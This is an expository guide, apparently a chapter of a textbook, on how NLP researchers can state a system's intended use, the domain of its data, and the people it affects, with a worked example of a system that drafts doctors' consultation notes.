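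A team that combines several uses under one broad label needs more evidence. The MHRA describes a product that reads health records and makes several predictions, including the risk of sepsis and of cardiac arrest. A company that sells this product as one tool for deciding which patients need attention first must have evidence for every prediction.

Sometimes one artefact has two reasonable uses. Chamoun and colleagues intend their tool both for surveying whole fields and for giving authors feedback on their writing. It helps to state the two uses separately, because a wrong label matters less in a survey of a hundred papers than to an author who receives only one result.

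### Choosing the out-of-scope uses

No paper can list everything its artefact is not for. One way to find the likely cases is to change one part of the use sentence at a time:

| Part changed | Resulting use |
|---|---|
| User | A patient reads the draft without a doctor |
| Action | The draft goes into the record unread |
| Data | The conversation takes place through an interpreter |
| Goal | An insurer uses the summary to decide on a claim |

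The team can then keep the uses that somebody might plausibly try and that it has not tested.

Companies have a strong reason to set such limits, because if a company does not specify which patients its software is for, the MHRA assumes the largest possible group and expects evidence for all of them. The agency's example is software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. In the original statement, the software monitors "patients with diabetes" and alerts "users" when a patient needs a referral, although the developers had trained it only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The improved statement limits the patients to that group and the task to identifying the first stage of the disease. It also names trained optometrists as the users, lists the compatible scanners and gives a minimum accuracy. The agency advises companies in this position to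 rule out type 1 diabetes explicitly, but its improved statement doesn't do so.

The MHRA also offers a general test for a statement of purpose, which is whether a trial could show that the product achieves that purpose. "Address the burden of documentation" fails because it doesn't specify what to measure, but a team could test "Reduce the time doctors spend writing notes" by timing doctors with and without the system.

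An out-of-scope statement is of little use if the rest of the text contradicts it. In one example in the MHRA guidance on voice technology, a company says its software only summarises, but the software also offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses. The agency counts it as a medical device despite the disclaimers. In another example, the software does exactly the same as the ordinary summariser, but the company claims that it guides diagnosis and improves patient outcomes, which is enough to make it a medical device. A research paper contradicts itself in a similar way if its introduction promises better outcomes for patients but its limitations section warns against clinical use.

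### Checking that the technique fits the application

A statement can answer all six questions and still describe something that would not work. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that among papers whose authors aim to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% rely on classification and only 31% include a way to retrieve evidence. Good fact-checkers concentrate on finding evidence, judging its sources and explaining it to readers, so a program that labels claims true or false replaces only a small part of their job.

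The 31% is the more worrying figure. A system can reasonably classify a claim after gathering evidence about it, but a system that cannot look for evidence lacks the central part of the work it is supposed to take over.

Authors can apply the same check by listing each thing the person does now and finding the part of the system that does it. A doctor writing a note summarises the conversation, but may also add an allergy from the patient's record that nobody mentioned. A system given only the transcript cannot add it. The consultation team can either give the system access to the record or promise a summary of the conversation instead of a complete note.

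### Checking that evidence links the application to the goal

A system that does its task well may still not achieve its intended goal. For example, a fact-checking tool might retrieve ten documents that all repeat the same source, and a user in a hurry might take the number of documents as proof. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore recorded whether authors cite any research to support the use they propose. Only 18% of the clear framings are supported by a citation. None of the vague framings are, because the coding rules treat a vague framing as too unclear to support.

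The 18% is probably an overestimate. The coders counted a citation even if the cited work did not support the claim. One work cited as evidence that fully automated fact-checking is effective, for example, only suggests that the task might be relevant. The coders also nearly always counted papers motivated by scientific curiosity as supported, because these papers usually discuss earlier work that makes the research seem worthwhile. The share among papers with a practical goal is therefore probably lower.

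Some authors instead argue from human practice that because fact-checkers cannot keep up with the number of false claims, a machine should do the work. This is a reason to want automation, but it does not show that automation would be effective. The consultation team would make the same mistake if it argued that automatic summaries must save doctors time because human scribes do.

A small study can provide better support. Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommend the approach of Fan and colleagues (2020), who gave online workers short briefs of evidence produced by their system and found that the workers judged claims more accurately. This supports using the system to help readers judge claims, but authors would need a different study to show that it reduces the spread of false claims. If authors cannot run a study and find no relevant research, they can still ask intended users what they need.

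The people in the study should resemble the intended users. The MHRA illustrates this with a story about a company whose software helps family doctors detect suspected gall bladder cancer on ultrasound scans. The company has tested the software only on scans made by specialists at a single leading centre, so it has to run a new study with family doctors, and approval takes two more years.

### The objection from unplanned uses

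Some philosophers of technology doubt that designers' intentions matter much once other people have the artefact. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) builds on an argument by Michael Klenk against the theory that an artefact's moral value depends on what its designer meant it to do. The designer's original intention is fixed, so the theory cannot explain how an object becomes morally better or worse as people find new uses for it. Intentions are also hard to discover. If a second engineer copies a design exactly but for a different purpose, the two objects are identical but the intentions behind them differ, and the theory offers no way to decide which intention counts.

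Klenk and Tollon focus instead on *affordances*, the actions that an object makes possible for particular people in particular circumstances. A desk affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal, whatever the carpenter intended. Tollon adds that design can make some actions more inviting than others. If the summariser's screen has a large "save" button and hides the transcript, doctors will probably skip the check even if the paper tells them to do it.

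Schlichtkrull and colleagues partly accept the objection, acknowledging that intended use is only one way to understand an artefact and that a complete analysis would include how organisations use it in practice. But the objection is to a theory of where an artefact's value comes from, and authors do not need that theory to write a statement of intended use. Readers can learn from the statement which use the authors considered and which claims they should be able to support, even if other people later use the artefact for something else.

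Writing the intention down also makes it much easier to discover, as Tollon grants. The copied design is still a problem, because a model can pass from person to person and each may have a different purpose. The practical solution is for anyone who adapts a model to a new purpose to write a new statement.

The MHRA considers both intentions and affordances. It judges a product's purpose as an outside observer would, from what the company publishes, such as labels, instructions and advertising. Companies must also document misuse they could reasonably foresee. The MHRA wants them to reduce the risk through design first and treats warnings as the weakest form of protection.

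Authors can ask what their artefact makes easy, as well as what they built it for. If the answer includes something harmful or untested, they can change the design or add that use to the out-of-scope list.

### General-purpose language models

Intended use is hardest to define for a large language model that accepts almost any written request. Its developers cannot name a single task or group of users. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a heading for intended usage, under which the company recommends the model for applications that require:

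- agentic performance (carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision)
- advanced coding
- understanding of long inputs, or of inputs that combine text with other media such as images
- the development of algorithms

These are mostly abilities, and the list does not mention users or settings. A hospital could not tell from it whether the model is suitable for summarising consultations. (Google has newer models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon that the company updated in October 2026.)

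Google leaves much of the choice of use to its customers. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it hopes more information on intended uses will help developers build responsible products. Google Cloud, which sells access to the models, warns customers that their use may raise further concerns and limitations, and makes them responsible for following its policies on acceptable and prohibited uses.

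Under this arrangement, the company that trains a general model describes its abilities and forbids some uses, and the people who build something with the model decide what it is for. A team that prompts Gemini to summarise consultations therefore needs to answer the same six questions as a team that trains its own model, because the doctors, patients and possible errors are the same.

However, stating a narrow purpose does not guarantee that a product will stay within it. The MHRA warns that products built on generative AI may go beyond their intended purpose even when the user has not asked them to, for example by adding invented information. The agency does not automatically treat this as a new intended purpose, but it expects companies to design products that behave consistently with the original one.

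Participants in the MHRA workshop did not think disclaimers were enough to achieve this. They suggested restricting a product to predefined requests, blocking diagnoses in non-clinical tools and advising users to see a professional if they enter something that suggests a serious risk. They also recommended watching customer reviews for signs of unplanned use. But they recognised that people may abandon a restricted product for a general chatbot that answers anything.

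#### Tested uses and prohibited uses

Developers can set limits by stating the few uses they have tested or by listing the uses they prohibit. These approaches differ mainly in how a reader should treat an unlisted use.

| | Tested uses | Prohibited uses |
|---|---|---|
| What the list contains | Uses for which the developers have evidence | Uses that the developers forbid |
| What a reader can assume about other uses | Nobody has tested them | The developers allow them, but may not have tested them |
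| Where it works best | An artefact with a known task | A model with too many uses to list |
| Main weakness | Gives no rule against harmful uses | Readers may mistake permission for evidence |

The last weakness matters most for well-intentioned users. A doctor might read a usage policy, find no rule against summarising consultations and conclude that the model does it well, even though its summaries could leave out a patient's allergy.

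A list of prohibited uses is more helpful against deliberate harm than a warning that some uses are untested. Someone planning a fraud will not care about the warning, but a company that hosts the model can close the accounts of users who break its rules. Researchers who publish a model for download usually cannot do this, because they no longer control the copies.

For most research artefacts, a short list of tested uses is therefore more informative, with a few out-of-scope uses added to prevent likely mistakes. Researchers who release a general-purpose model can do the same by naming the tasks they evaluated, stating who they had in mind for each and explaining that any other use needs a new evaluation.

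### Repairing the consultation paper's opening

The consultation paper's original opening was:

> Clinical documentation places a heavy burden on health services, and we address it with a model that automatically summarises doctor–patient consultations.

The team can repair it one phrase at a time.

| Original wording | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "a heavy burden on health services" | Nobody can measure it | Name the time that family doctors spend writing notes |
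| "we address it" | Claims an effect without evidence | Make it a goal and admit that the team has not measured it |
| "automatically" | Could mean that nobody reviews the summary | Explain what the doctor checks and when |
| "summarises" | Does not explain what the summary is for | Call it a draft of the doctor's note |
| "doctor–patient consultations" | Does not mention other people whose information the system processes | Add people who come up in the conversation |

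The original also omits who controls the system and which uses are out of scope. With these added, the new opening is:

> Our system drafts notes from transcripts of consultations between family doctors and their patients. The doctor edits the draft and checks medicines, doses and allergies against the transcript before saving the note to the patient's record. The doctor's practice decides whether to use the system. The system processes everything the doctor and patient say, including remarks about other people. It is meant to reduce the time doctors spend writing notes, but we have not yet measured whether it does. We did not build or test it for writing letters to patients, suggesting diagnoses or saving notes without review.

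This is about 100 words long, compared with 21 for the original. If it doesn't fit in the abstract, the team can put the one-sentence version there and the full statement in the introduction.

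## Stating the domain

The consultation paper's repaired opening states who uses the drafts, but not what kind of consultation the team trained and tested the system on. The patients might be real or played by actors, and they might be talking in a quiet studio in London or by phone in rural Texas. Authors often use a single label for all this, such as "the medical domain", which can mean several different things.

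### What "domain" means

*Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) gives the formal machine learning definition of a domain as D = {𝒳, P(X)}, where 𝒳 covers all the inputs a model could receive and P(X) describes how likely each input is. A *domain shift* occurs when these probabilities differ between the training text and the text people use the model on. For example, "my chest feels tight" is much more likely in a medical consultation than in a newspaper.

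The definition is exact, but it does not help an author decide where a domain ends, because any two collections of text differ a little. Ramponi and Plank ask whether Twitter is one domain or a set of smaller ones. They observe that NLP researchers usually treat each dataset as a domain, whether its texts share a topic, a style, a genre or a level of formality. *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) quotes an earlier description of domain that also includes the difference between speech and writing.

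At least five meanings matter to someone describing a system:

| Meaning | Question | Example from the consultation paper |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is the text about? | Diabetes |
| Genre | What kind of text is it? | A conversation between a doctor and a patient |
| Source | Where did the team get it? | Recordings with actors |
| Language variety | Which language and dialect do people use? | English, mostly with southern English accents |
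| Institutional setting | What organisation does it come from? | A British family practice |

Two texts can match in one aspect of domain, such as topic, and differ in others, such as genre. A leaflet about diabetes and a consultation about diabetes are both "medical", but a model trained on leaflets may have had no interruptions or half-finished sentences in its training data.

Even a familiar domain label can be wrong. The Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles, has long been the standard example of news text, but Ramponi and Plank point out that it also contains reviews and some other kinds of prose.

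Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, suggests thinking of texts as points in a space with many dimensions, including topic, genre, dialect and the writer's age. A domain is a region of this space without sharp boundaries, and some texts are more typical of it than others. Nobody knows all the dimensions, so no description of a domain can be complete. Authors can still describe the dimensions they know about, which is more informative than a single label.

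### Whether readers can recognise a domain

Authors might use a few sample sentences to show readers what their data are like. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can identify the genre and topic of short extracts. They hired 12 people to label about 9,100 English sentences from 11 kinds of source, such as fiction, interviews and textbooks. Three people labelled each sentence, and the team repeated the exercise with five-sentence passages. The topics came from the Dewey Decimal library classification.

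The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which reads like Krippendorff's alpha:

| Choice | Single sentences | Five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 genres | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 broad topics | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 narrower topics | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 very narrow topics (smaller sample) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The majority's choice of genre matched the real source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. All three people labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from fiction. Longer passages didn't improve agreement on topics, partly because people shown a single sentence often agreed that it had no topic.

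Authors need to state where their data came from, even if they print examples, because people often cannot identify the genre or topic of a short extract. Barrett and colleagues showed this in an experiment that gave people fixed lists of labels. They also conclude that there is little human consensus on how to define domains, but their experiment does not support that broader claim, since they did not ask anyone for a definition.

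### What a change of domain can cost

Plank measured the cost for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. She trained taggers on *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested them on other English texts without further training. These are the results for the version that was most accurate on the newspaper:

| Test text | Words labelled correctly | Words not in the training data |
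|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 97.9% | 20% |
| Twitter, first sample | 92.3% | 28% |
| Emails | 92.2% | 29% |
| Answers on websites | 91.9% | 27% |
| Reviews by people over 45 | 87.7% | 22% |
| Reviews by people under 35 | 86.5% | 20% |
| Twitter, second sample | 67.2% | 52% |

The tagger got about one word in three wrong on the second Twitter sample, compared with one in fifty on the newspaper. It did much better on the first Twitter sample, so if a team gave its intended domain as "Twitter", readers would not know which accuracy to expect.

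Unfamiliar words probably explain much of the drop in accuracy on the second sample, but not the drop on the reviews. The reviews contain about the same share of unfamiliar words as the newspaper test, yet accuracy on them is at least ten percentage points lower. A team therefore cannot rely on comparing vocabulary to show that a model will stay accurate in a new domain.

These taggers are ten years old, and newer systems would probably lose less on the same texts. More recent evidence comes from chat models tested in different languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) re-examines a 2024 test that scored how harmless four models' answers were in ten languages. Vicuna's score fell from 94.0 in English to 18.4 in Bengali, and ChatGPT's fell from 99.0 to 62.6.

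Developers have since replaced those models too, but the test also shows why authors should report each domain separately. ChatGPT had the highest average, 85.6, while PaLM-2 scored at least 70.1 in every language, so PaLM-2 is the better choice for someone who needs a model for Bengali.

### General aims and news data

In summarisation, the most common mismatch between intended and actual domain seems to be that papers with a general aim use only news data. Of the 173 papers that Liu and colleagues coded as "general", 122 present new systems. About 52% of these use only news, as do about 77% of the 26 papers that present new metrics. All the datasets in the "general" group came from news.

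NLP researchers often use news because it is available. Most widely used summarisation datasets contain news, and according to Plank, it became the standard text of NLP mostly by historical coincidence.

The 52% is easy to misread, however, because the "general" code covers both papers that explicitly claim generality and papers that don't mention a domain. For example, two papers might each test a summarisation system only on news. One claims in its introduction that the system can summarise any document. The other mentions no domain in its introduction but clearly names the news datasets when describing the experiments. Both would count as general in intention and news in practice, although only the first makes a false claim. The second just needs a sentence in its introduction stating the domain.

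Liu and colleagues explain that they treat silence as an implicit claim to be general, which is reasonable because many readers will make the same assumption. But the review does not report silence and explicit claims separately, so the share of these papers with an explicit claim that goes beyond the data is at most 52% and could be far lower. The figure does show that in roughly 63 of all 224 system papers (28%), the authors used only news but set no limit in the introduction.

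The problem is more serious for metrics, because other researchers will use them to judge systems on new kinds of text. If the consultation team adopts a metric that its developers checked only against news summaries, the team inherits that limit and may not know about it.

### Naming the language

The most basic detail a paper can omit is the language it studies. In 2011, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked researchers to name that language even if it is English. By 2019, several colleagues had independently begun calling this the *Bender rule*. She recounts its history in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* and calls the rule "the bare minimum".

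She argues that leaving out the language's name makes work on English look as if it applies to language in general. English is unusual in ways that make some tasks easier. Spaces separate its words, each word has few forms, and word order is fairly fixed. A method that depends on spaces will need an extra step for Chinese or Thai, which a reader may not realise if the paper mentions only "text".

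Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, counted how often authors follow the rule of naming the language they study. One of them read 420 papers from the ACL's annual conference, ten for each year from 1979 to 2020, and 550 from LREC, a conference on language resources. A paper complied if it mentioned the language even once.

Authors named the language in 55% of the ACL papers. Another 13% did not need to name it, for example because they were purely theoretical, and the remaining 32% should have named it but did not. Compliance was much higher at LREC. Ducel and colleagues give it as 90% in their text, but they also list 440 compliant papers out of 550, which is 80%. Wherever they could work out the missing language, it was English.

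They then used a classifier to label nearly 14,000 papers from the two conferences. The ACL's rate stayed mostly between 50% and 60% over four decades, then rose in 2020, the last year they covered. That is too soon after Bender's 2019 article to tell whether the article had any effect.

A newer count by Yong and colleagues covers papers on the safety of large language models at ACL conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. Of the papers that studied only English, 50.6% never used the word "English". Every paper on other languages, or on several languages, named them.

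The 50.6% leaves out papers on other languages, so it does not mean that compliance has become worse. When those papers are included, about 39% of the safety papers fail to name their language. This is almost the same as the 37% in Ducel and colleagues' ACL sample once papers with no need to name one are excluded, though safety research may not be typical of NLP as a whole.

Even a paper about linguistic variety may not name the languages it covers. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (2024) examined 110 papers whose authors claimed to cover languages with very different structures, and found that four didn't name any.

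Readers cannot always infer what a paper leaves out. For *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction*, Gagnier and Kirubakaran (2026) each read the same 431 papers and listed the languages studied. Their lists matched exactly for only 73% of the papers. They agreed less about English (an alpha of 0.69) than about Portuguese (0.91), probably because authors who work on Portuguese name the language.

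Naming the language is only part of stating the domain. Bender notes that a model trained on one group of speakers may not work for others who speak the same language, and that researchers who write "Chinese" usually mean Mandarin without specifying it. For a system that depends on speech, the description should also include region and accent.

### Writing the domain statement

Authors can write the statement in four steps:

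1. State the intended domain, using each of the five meanings that applies.
2. State the actual domain, separately for training and test data if they differ.
3. List the differences.
4. For each difference, either limit the claim or test whether the system still works.

Limiting the claim takes less work, and it also affects what reviewers can fairly ask for. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) judged reviewers' comments at NLP conferences against the scope each paper stated. One reviewer wanted a paper on Korean to include Japanese. Barkhordar and colleagues count this as bias because the paper was explicitly limited to Korean. The request would be fair if the authors had claimed that their method worked across languages.

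As the Korean example shows, a clear limit doesn't prevent unreasonable requests. The most common type of negative bias found in the study was a demand for results in other languages that the authors had never claimed to cover. But authors who have stated a limit can at least point to it in their reply.

To test the transfer, the team runs the unchanged system on a sample from the intended domain and reports that result separately. An average over old and new data could hide a failure, as it did with the chat models.

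Suppose the consultation team trained and tested its system on 600 consultations with actors. Its list of differences might look like this:

| Feature | Intended domain | Actual domain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty | Family medicine | Ten common complaints in family medicine | Limit the claim to these complaints |
| Patients | Real patients | Actors | Test on real consultations |
| Language | English | English | None needed |
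| Accent | Any accent heard in the practice | Mostly southern English | Test on other accents |
| Country | United Kingdom | England | Limit the claim to England |
| Recording | Busy consulting room, automatic transcript | Quiet studio, transcript typed by hand | Test on automatic transcripts |

A speaker's accent can affect even a system that works from transcripts. In a real practice, speech-recognition software would probably produce the transcript, and it may make more mistakes with some accents than with others. If it turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the summariser receives the wrong dose and cannot detect the error from the transcript. Background noise can cause the same kind of error.

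If the team can afford only one test, it should use automatic transcripts of real consultations, because every practice that adopts the system would depend on them. Until then, it can write:

> We intend this system for English-language consultations about ten common complaints (listed in the appendix) in family practices in England. We trained and tested it on 600 consultations between family doctors and actors playing patients. Most speakers had southern English accents. We recorded them in a quiet studio and typed the transcripts by hand. We have not tested the system with real patients, with other accents or on automatic transcripts from a busy consulting room, and its accuracy may be lower in these conditions.

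The statement takes about 80 words and fits beside the intended use in the introduction. More details about the speakers, such as their ages, can go in a data statement, a separate description of the people behind a dataset.

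## Naming the people affected and what they gain or lose

The consultation paper's new opening mentions doctors, patients, the practice and people who come up in conversation. But it gives a benefit only for the doctors and mentions no harms. The team needs a list of everyone the system could affect and, for each group, a gain or loss specific enough to check.

### Finding the stakeholders

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed *value sensitive design*, in which designers first identify the stakeholders, then find out what they value, and then design the technology to support those values. The approach distinguishes *direct stakeholders*, who use the technology, from *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected when other people use it.

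Researchers define direct stakeholders differently. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, also include people whom a system affects immediately. By their definition, a job applicant is a direct stakeholder in a program that sorts applications even if she never uses it, while the narrower definition makes her an indirect stakeholder. Whether a paper lists her as a stakeholder matters more than which label it gives her.

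Bender (2019), in *A Typology of Ethical Risks in Language Technology*, applied the distinction to NLP. She divided direct stakeholders by whether they chose to use the system, and indirect stakeholders by how the system comes to affect them:

| Group | Bender's example | Consultation system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, by choice | Someone uses a voice assistant that does not work for their dialect | A doctor decides to try the drafts |
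| Direct, not by choice | A virtual agent interviews a job applicant and scores her badly because of her dialect | A practice makes its doctors use the drafts |
| Indirect, subject of a query | Someone else enters a man's words into a translation system, and the police arrest him because of an error | The system summarises what a patient said |
| Indirect, contributor to a large collection of text | Automatic captions garble a speaker's words, so search engines cannot find them | A language model learned from a patient's posts on a health forum |
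| Indirect, subject of stereotypes | A program rejects a CV because it has learned to prefer typically "masculine" hobbies | A draft describes some patients' pain in more doubtful terms |

Whether users chose the system is easy to overlook. A doctor whose practice requires it must keep using it even if the drafts are poor, so the same error harms her more than it harms a doctor who chose the system and can stop using it.

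The 2019 list leaves out the people who label data. Bender (2020) added annotators and crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) to the direct stakeholders. She also pointed out that people may contribute data unwittingly.

Newman-Griffis, Lehman and colleagues (2021), in *Translational NLP*, list stakeholders for a different purpose, which is to turn research into working applications. They describe three roles according to what each contributes:

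- *NLP experts* know about models, data and how language carries information.
- *Subject matter experts*, such as doctors or lawyers, know which information matters, where to find it and what an output means in practice.
- *End users* bring the constraints of the place where they work, such as slow computers, limited data and their organisation's priorities.

A family doctor could be both a subject matter expert and an end user. The patient fits none of the three roles well, because she neither builds the system nor uses it to find information. The list helps a team decide whose knowledge a project needs, but a team that used it to look for possible harm could miss the patient, who is the person most at risk.

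Five questions cover most of the people in these lists. The first three build on the questions about intended use, and the answers are again for the consultation paper.

1. *Whose words go in?* Besides the doctor and the patient, a parent or an interpreter may speak. The training data also involve the actors who played patients and the typists who transcribed them.
2. *Who reads or acts on the output?* After the doctor, a hospital specialist may rely on the note years later, and the patient may ask to see it.
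3. *Who decides whether to use the system?* The practice does. Bender expects buyers to ask whether a model is likely to work for their own clientele, so authors need to give them enough information to answer.
4. *Whose work changes?* Doctors check drafts instead of writing notes, and medical typists may lose work.
5. *For whom might it work less well?* The team's own tests leave out most regional accents, and nobody has tried the system with an interpreter.

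### From a mention to a say in the design

Once a group is on the list, the team has to decide how to involve it. Gaudeau and colleagues distinguish three levels of inclusion. At the low level, people only supply data as test subjects. At the middling level, they label data or judge the output but have no say in the design. At the high level, they are integral to designing and carrying out the research. About a third of the inclusions in the education papers were at the high level. A doctor who only lets the team record her consultations would be at the low level, one who rates the drafts would be at the middling level, and one who helps decide what a draft should contain would be at the high level.

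These levels describe what people do, but not whether their participation makes any difference. A team could hold long design meetings with doctors and then build what it had already planned. Authors can show whether participation mattered by reporting what people asked for, what the team changed and which requests it turned down.

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) also ask, in *Language (Technology) is Power*, who decides whether a system should exist. Value sensitive design takes account of people's values, and participatory design involves those people in the design process. But Blodgett and colleagues note that technical fixes for unfair systems usually assume the system should exist and leave decisions about deployment to technologists. A project could ask patients how a draft should look without asking whether they want a machine to process the conversation.

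#### What nineteen teachers changed

Gaudeau and colleagues present an education paper, *From End-Users to Co-Designers* (Galletti and Cesaroni, 2025), as a model for involving teachers. Galletti and Cesaroni studied ARTIS, a web-based tool for children up to age 11 who have difficulty reading. ARTIS reads texts aloud, illustrates keywords with small pictures, and sets comprehension exercises, some of which a language model generates.

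Nineteen teachers from a school in Narni, Italy, filled in a questionnaire about technology and AI, tried ARTIS for an hour without training, and then discussed it in a focus group. In the questionnaire, 89% thought AI could benefit inclusive education. After using the tool, they became more critical and much more specific. The change of format may explain part of this, since people can raise objections more easily in a group discussion than in a questionnaire. But the teachers could comment on the order in which ARTIS shows its pictures only because they had seen it.

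The teachers' comments led to several planned changes:

| Teachers' concern | Planned change |
|---|---|
| Pictures and keywords appear before children have tried to understand the text themselves | Let teachers reverse the order |
| Some pictures are unclear | Let teachers define and adjust the visual aids |
| Teachers cannot see how the AI makes its choices | Explain the reasons for its feedback, in adjustable detail |
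| Teachers want to stay in control of the lesson | Let them choose when and how the AI helps |

Technical tests tend to miss concerns like the first one. Even if the keywords are correct and the pictures accurate, showing them too early could do part of the child's work for her.

Galletti and Cesaroni write that the next phase of development had "started" to turn these requests into design changes. They do not report a finished version or a second session in which the teachers could judge it. The study took place at one school, and no children took part.

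The ARTIS paper does not quite demonstrate designing with teachers "from the outset", though Gaudeau and colleagues cite it in support of that practice. Earlier versions of ARTIS had appeared in 2023 and 2024, and speech and language therapists had already checked its keywords, so the teachers were correcting a tool whose purpose and main features other people had chosen. Gaudeau and colleagues also praise a stronger example of early influence, a benchmark of maths word problems by Wang and colleagues (2025). That team interviewed primary school teachers, whose answers shaped the benchmark's standard for a meaningful picture. Any system later tested on the benchmark has to meet that standard.

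### Stating a harm so that others can check it

Many authors who write about harm use the word "bias" without explaining what they mean. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in NLP systems and found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. For example, one paper says that *word embeddings*, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, implicate many systems "in scaling up social injustice". It does not explain what the injustice is or how word embeddings would contribute to it. Blodgett and colleagues also found no apparent ethical reason for the work in 32% of the papers, which often discussed only how well a system performs.

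Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to state which behaviour of a system is harmful, to whom, in what way and why. They illustrate the difference with research on African-American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Several papers report that language tools work less well on text in this variety, and leave it at that. Two others report that programs for detecting toxic language score such tweets as more offensive, and their authors add three possible consequences:

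- People may think less of the variety.
- Platforms may remove more of its speakers' tweets.
- Speakers may have to change how they write to avoid this.

A critic can investigate each of these, for instance by counting removed tweets. Blodgett and colleagues still want a fuller explanation of why it matters. Schools, landlords and courts have long penalised people for speaking this way, so a program that marks their tweets as offensive adds to an existing injustice.

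They also distinguish between two kinds of harm. *Allocational harm* occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups. *Representational harm* occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists. If the consultation system left out more symptoms for patients with certain accents, and those patients got fewer referrals as a result, the harm would be allocational. If it more often wrote in its drafts that patients from one group "claim" to be in pain, the harm would be representational, even if every patient got the same treatment.

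Authors often cite an allocational harm as their motivation but then study something else. Of the 146 papers, 30 mention allocational harm in their motivation, but only four offer a way to measure or reduce it. Many authors measure stereotypes in word embeddings and justify the work by imagining how those stereotypes would affect a program that sorts job applications, but they don't test such a program. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating the stereotype as a harm in its own right. Authors could then limit their claims to what they measured.

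Both kinds concern differences between groups. A missing allergy can injure any patient, so a team that looks only for bias may overlook it.

#### Bias statements

The organisers of the 2020 Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP made this advice a requirement. Every paper had to include a *bias statement* describing the harm, who suffers it and the values behind judging it harmful, as Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Write a Bias Statement*. They also ask authors to consider what their definition of bias might overlook. Each paper had one reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences, who paid particular attention to the statement.

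One of their examples comes from a paper by Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas on gender and occupations in word embeddings. It can be divided into four parts:

| Part | What the authors wrote, in brief |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The system associates certain professions with one gender by default |
| People affected | Men and women |
| Kind of harm | It spreads stereotypes about what they can do, may do or should do |
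| Values and assumptions | Systems should counteract gender imbalances, and better training would let them |

The last row combines a value with a prediction. A reader who shares the value can still doubt that removing the association from the embeddings would affect real imbalances, and can look for evidence.

Hardmeier and colleagues also give a model sentence about toxicity detection, but it swaps two varieties of English. It describes systems that treat mainstream American English as more toxic than African-American English, and then explains how this harms speakers of African-American English. A reader can notice the mistake because the sentence specifies a behaviour and a group, but couldn't find an equivalent mistake in a sentence about "social injustice".

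Several authors told the organisers that the reviewers' comments were useful, and the organisers planned to keep the process. This evidence is encouraging but weak because Hardmeier and colleagues did not compare the papers with those from a workshop without the requirement.

#### A pattern for harms and benefits

The four parts fit into one sentence:

> When the system [does something], [these people] [experience this consequence], which is harmful because [reason].

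The consultation team might first write that "errors could affect vulnerable patients". With the pattern, this becomes:

> When a draft omits an allergy and the doctor does not notice, the patient, who has no chance to correct the draft, may receive a drug that causes a harmful reaction.

The team can count how many drafts omit an allergy that the patient mentioned. It can also give doctors drafts with known omissions and count how many omissions they miss. No experiment can settle the reason, but stating it lets readers object. They could argue, for example, that patients should see the draft before the doctor saves it.

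The pattern also helps with harms that authors have only partly described. Liu and colleagues mention a paper on meeting summaries, which reports that annotators tended to write "he" even though the data rarely contained gender information. The paper does not discuss the consequences, but Liu and colleagues suggest that summaries might, for example, reproduce stereotypes or attribute a speaker's views to someone else.

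A benefit needs the same detail, along with a comparison. "Doctors who edit a draft finish the note sooner than doctors who write it themselves, with no more errors" gives the team two things to measure.

### Benefits and costs that authors overlook

The most common benefit that summarisation researchers intend for users is less work, which is the aim in 40 of the 74 papers that mention users in Liu and colleagues' review. The researchers want to speed up, automate or replace part of someone's job, for instance by summarising meetings, emails or medical files. Liu and colleagues found that researchers seldom test whether their summaries reduce anyone's work.

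Saving labour is a good aim, but authors also need to consider who benefits from the time saved. If a medical practice fills that time with extra appointments, it gains income and some patients get seen sooner, but the doctor may be just as tired as before. Similarly, Gaudeau and colleagues point out that automated essay scoring is valuable to large testing organisations because it reduces the need for human markers, who may not regard this as a benefit. They also distinguish between relieving teachers by automating their work and helping them do more with their own skills. A consultation system could help a doctor in the second way by reminding her of a symptom she hadn't followed up, although this might take more time.

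The people who use a system are also rarely its data subjects, the people whose words it processes. In fact-checking research, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that intended users and data subjects overlapped in only 8% of clear framings and in none of the vague ones. A system's mistakes can therefore harm people who don't benefit from it. A journalist who uses a program to find false claims saves time even if it wrongly flags some posts, but the people who wrote those posts may lose readers or their reputation.

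The same study found that authors mention data subjects almost as often in vague framings (39%) as in clear ones (45%), but hardly ever mention users in vague ones. This is probably because authors have to describe their data anyway. So stating that a dataset contains posts by social media users does not show that anyone considered how the system might affect them.

In the consultation system, the doctor is also a data subject. She can correct a draft that misquotes her, but the patient can do so only if the practice lets her read the draft.

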